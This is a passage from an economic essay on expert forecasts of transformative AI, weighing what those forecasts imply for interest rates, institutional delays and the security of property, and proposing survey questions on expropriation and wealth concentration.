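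Experts also forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. They gave a 35% chance to level 8, which includes electricity. They gave 24% to level 9, which includes agriculture, and 11% to level 10, which includes the rise of humans. So they saw about a one-in-three chance that AI would matter more than electricity. Their average forecast had risen only slightly in nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06.

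Some forecasters expect change much sooner. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a debate published on 27 November 2026. In it, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, whereas Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. They also disagreed about how well such AIs would treat humans and how much it matters that today's AIs seem fairly nice.

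Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between their probabilities wasn't huge, but it would have a large effect on interest rates. Suppose an explosion would bring 30% growth from the start of 2029, and growth would otherwise stay at 1%. With the earlier values for impatience and θ, investors who shared Erdil's 20% would want about 4.0% interest on a ten-year loan, while those who thought the chance was 50% would want about 8.0%. Present rates fit Erdil's view much better than Kokotajlo's, unless an explosion would leave most savers no richer.

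Many economists now take rapid change seriously without quantifying it. *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), a statement announced on 13 July, warns that AI may become "radically more powerful over the next 10 years". It says this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It names large-scale job losses as a risk and higher living standards as an opportunity. Its signatories included sixteen Nobel laureates, and close to 1,800 people had signed by the time Forbes (2026) wrote about it.

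People with very different forecasts could sign the statement because it uses the words "may" and "could". Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, told Lichtenberg (2026) that economists were "driving in the fog". The statement is good evidence that leading economists consider a fast transformation possible, but not that they think it likely.

### Institutions as a brake

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI will transform society but expect people and organisations to determine how quickly. AI might discover drugs much faster, for example, but each drug would still need clinical trials that take years. They want to speed up such steps where that is safe, and they regard existing institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan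 and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and expected its economic effects to take decades.

If they are right, owners would have more time to adapt, and courts and regulators more time to write rules for AI agents. Low interest rates also fit this view better than they fit an expectation of imminent upheaval. But slow institutions can delay only the changes that need somebody's consent. A hospital can wait for a trial before it uses a new drug, but a thief doesn't need approval to use a new hacking tool. AI developers can also automate their own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to change. Slow institutions might therefore delay the benefits of AI more than they delay the attacks, unless they improve their defences in time.

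### Questions about property

Survey questions directly about theft, expropriation or monopoly under advanced AI are hard to find. The nearest published question in the institute's spring survey is about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, which 57.5% of experts expected to be positive. An expert could give that answer while expecting a few companies to own nearly everything, or governments to confiscate those companies and share out the proceeds. The question about AI's importance is just as ambiguous, since an important technology can bring both security and conquest, as agriculture did.

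METR, a group that tests AI models, worked with the institute on a pilot survey about what would happen if AI sped up AI research (METR, 2025). Only 8 experts and 10 superforecasters took part, forecasting both the acceleration and its social effects.

To measure expected insecurity directly, researchers could ask survey respondents how likely it is that someone who holds $100,000 of ordinary shares in 2030 will lose legal title to them by 2040 without compensation. An answer of 10% would imply a risk of about 1% a year. The researchers would need a separate question about how much those shares will be worth. To measure expected concentration, they could ask what fraction of all wealth the richest 1% will own, and whether AIs will own any.
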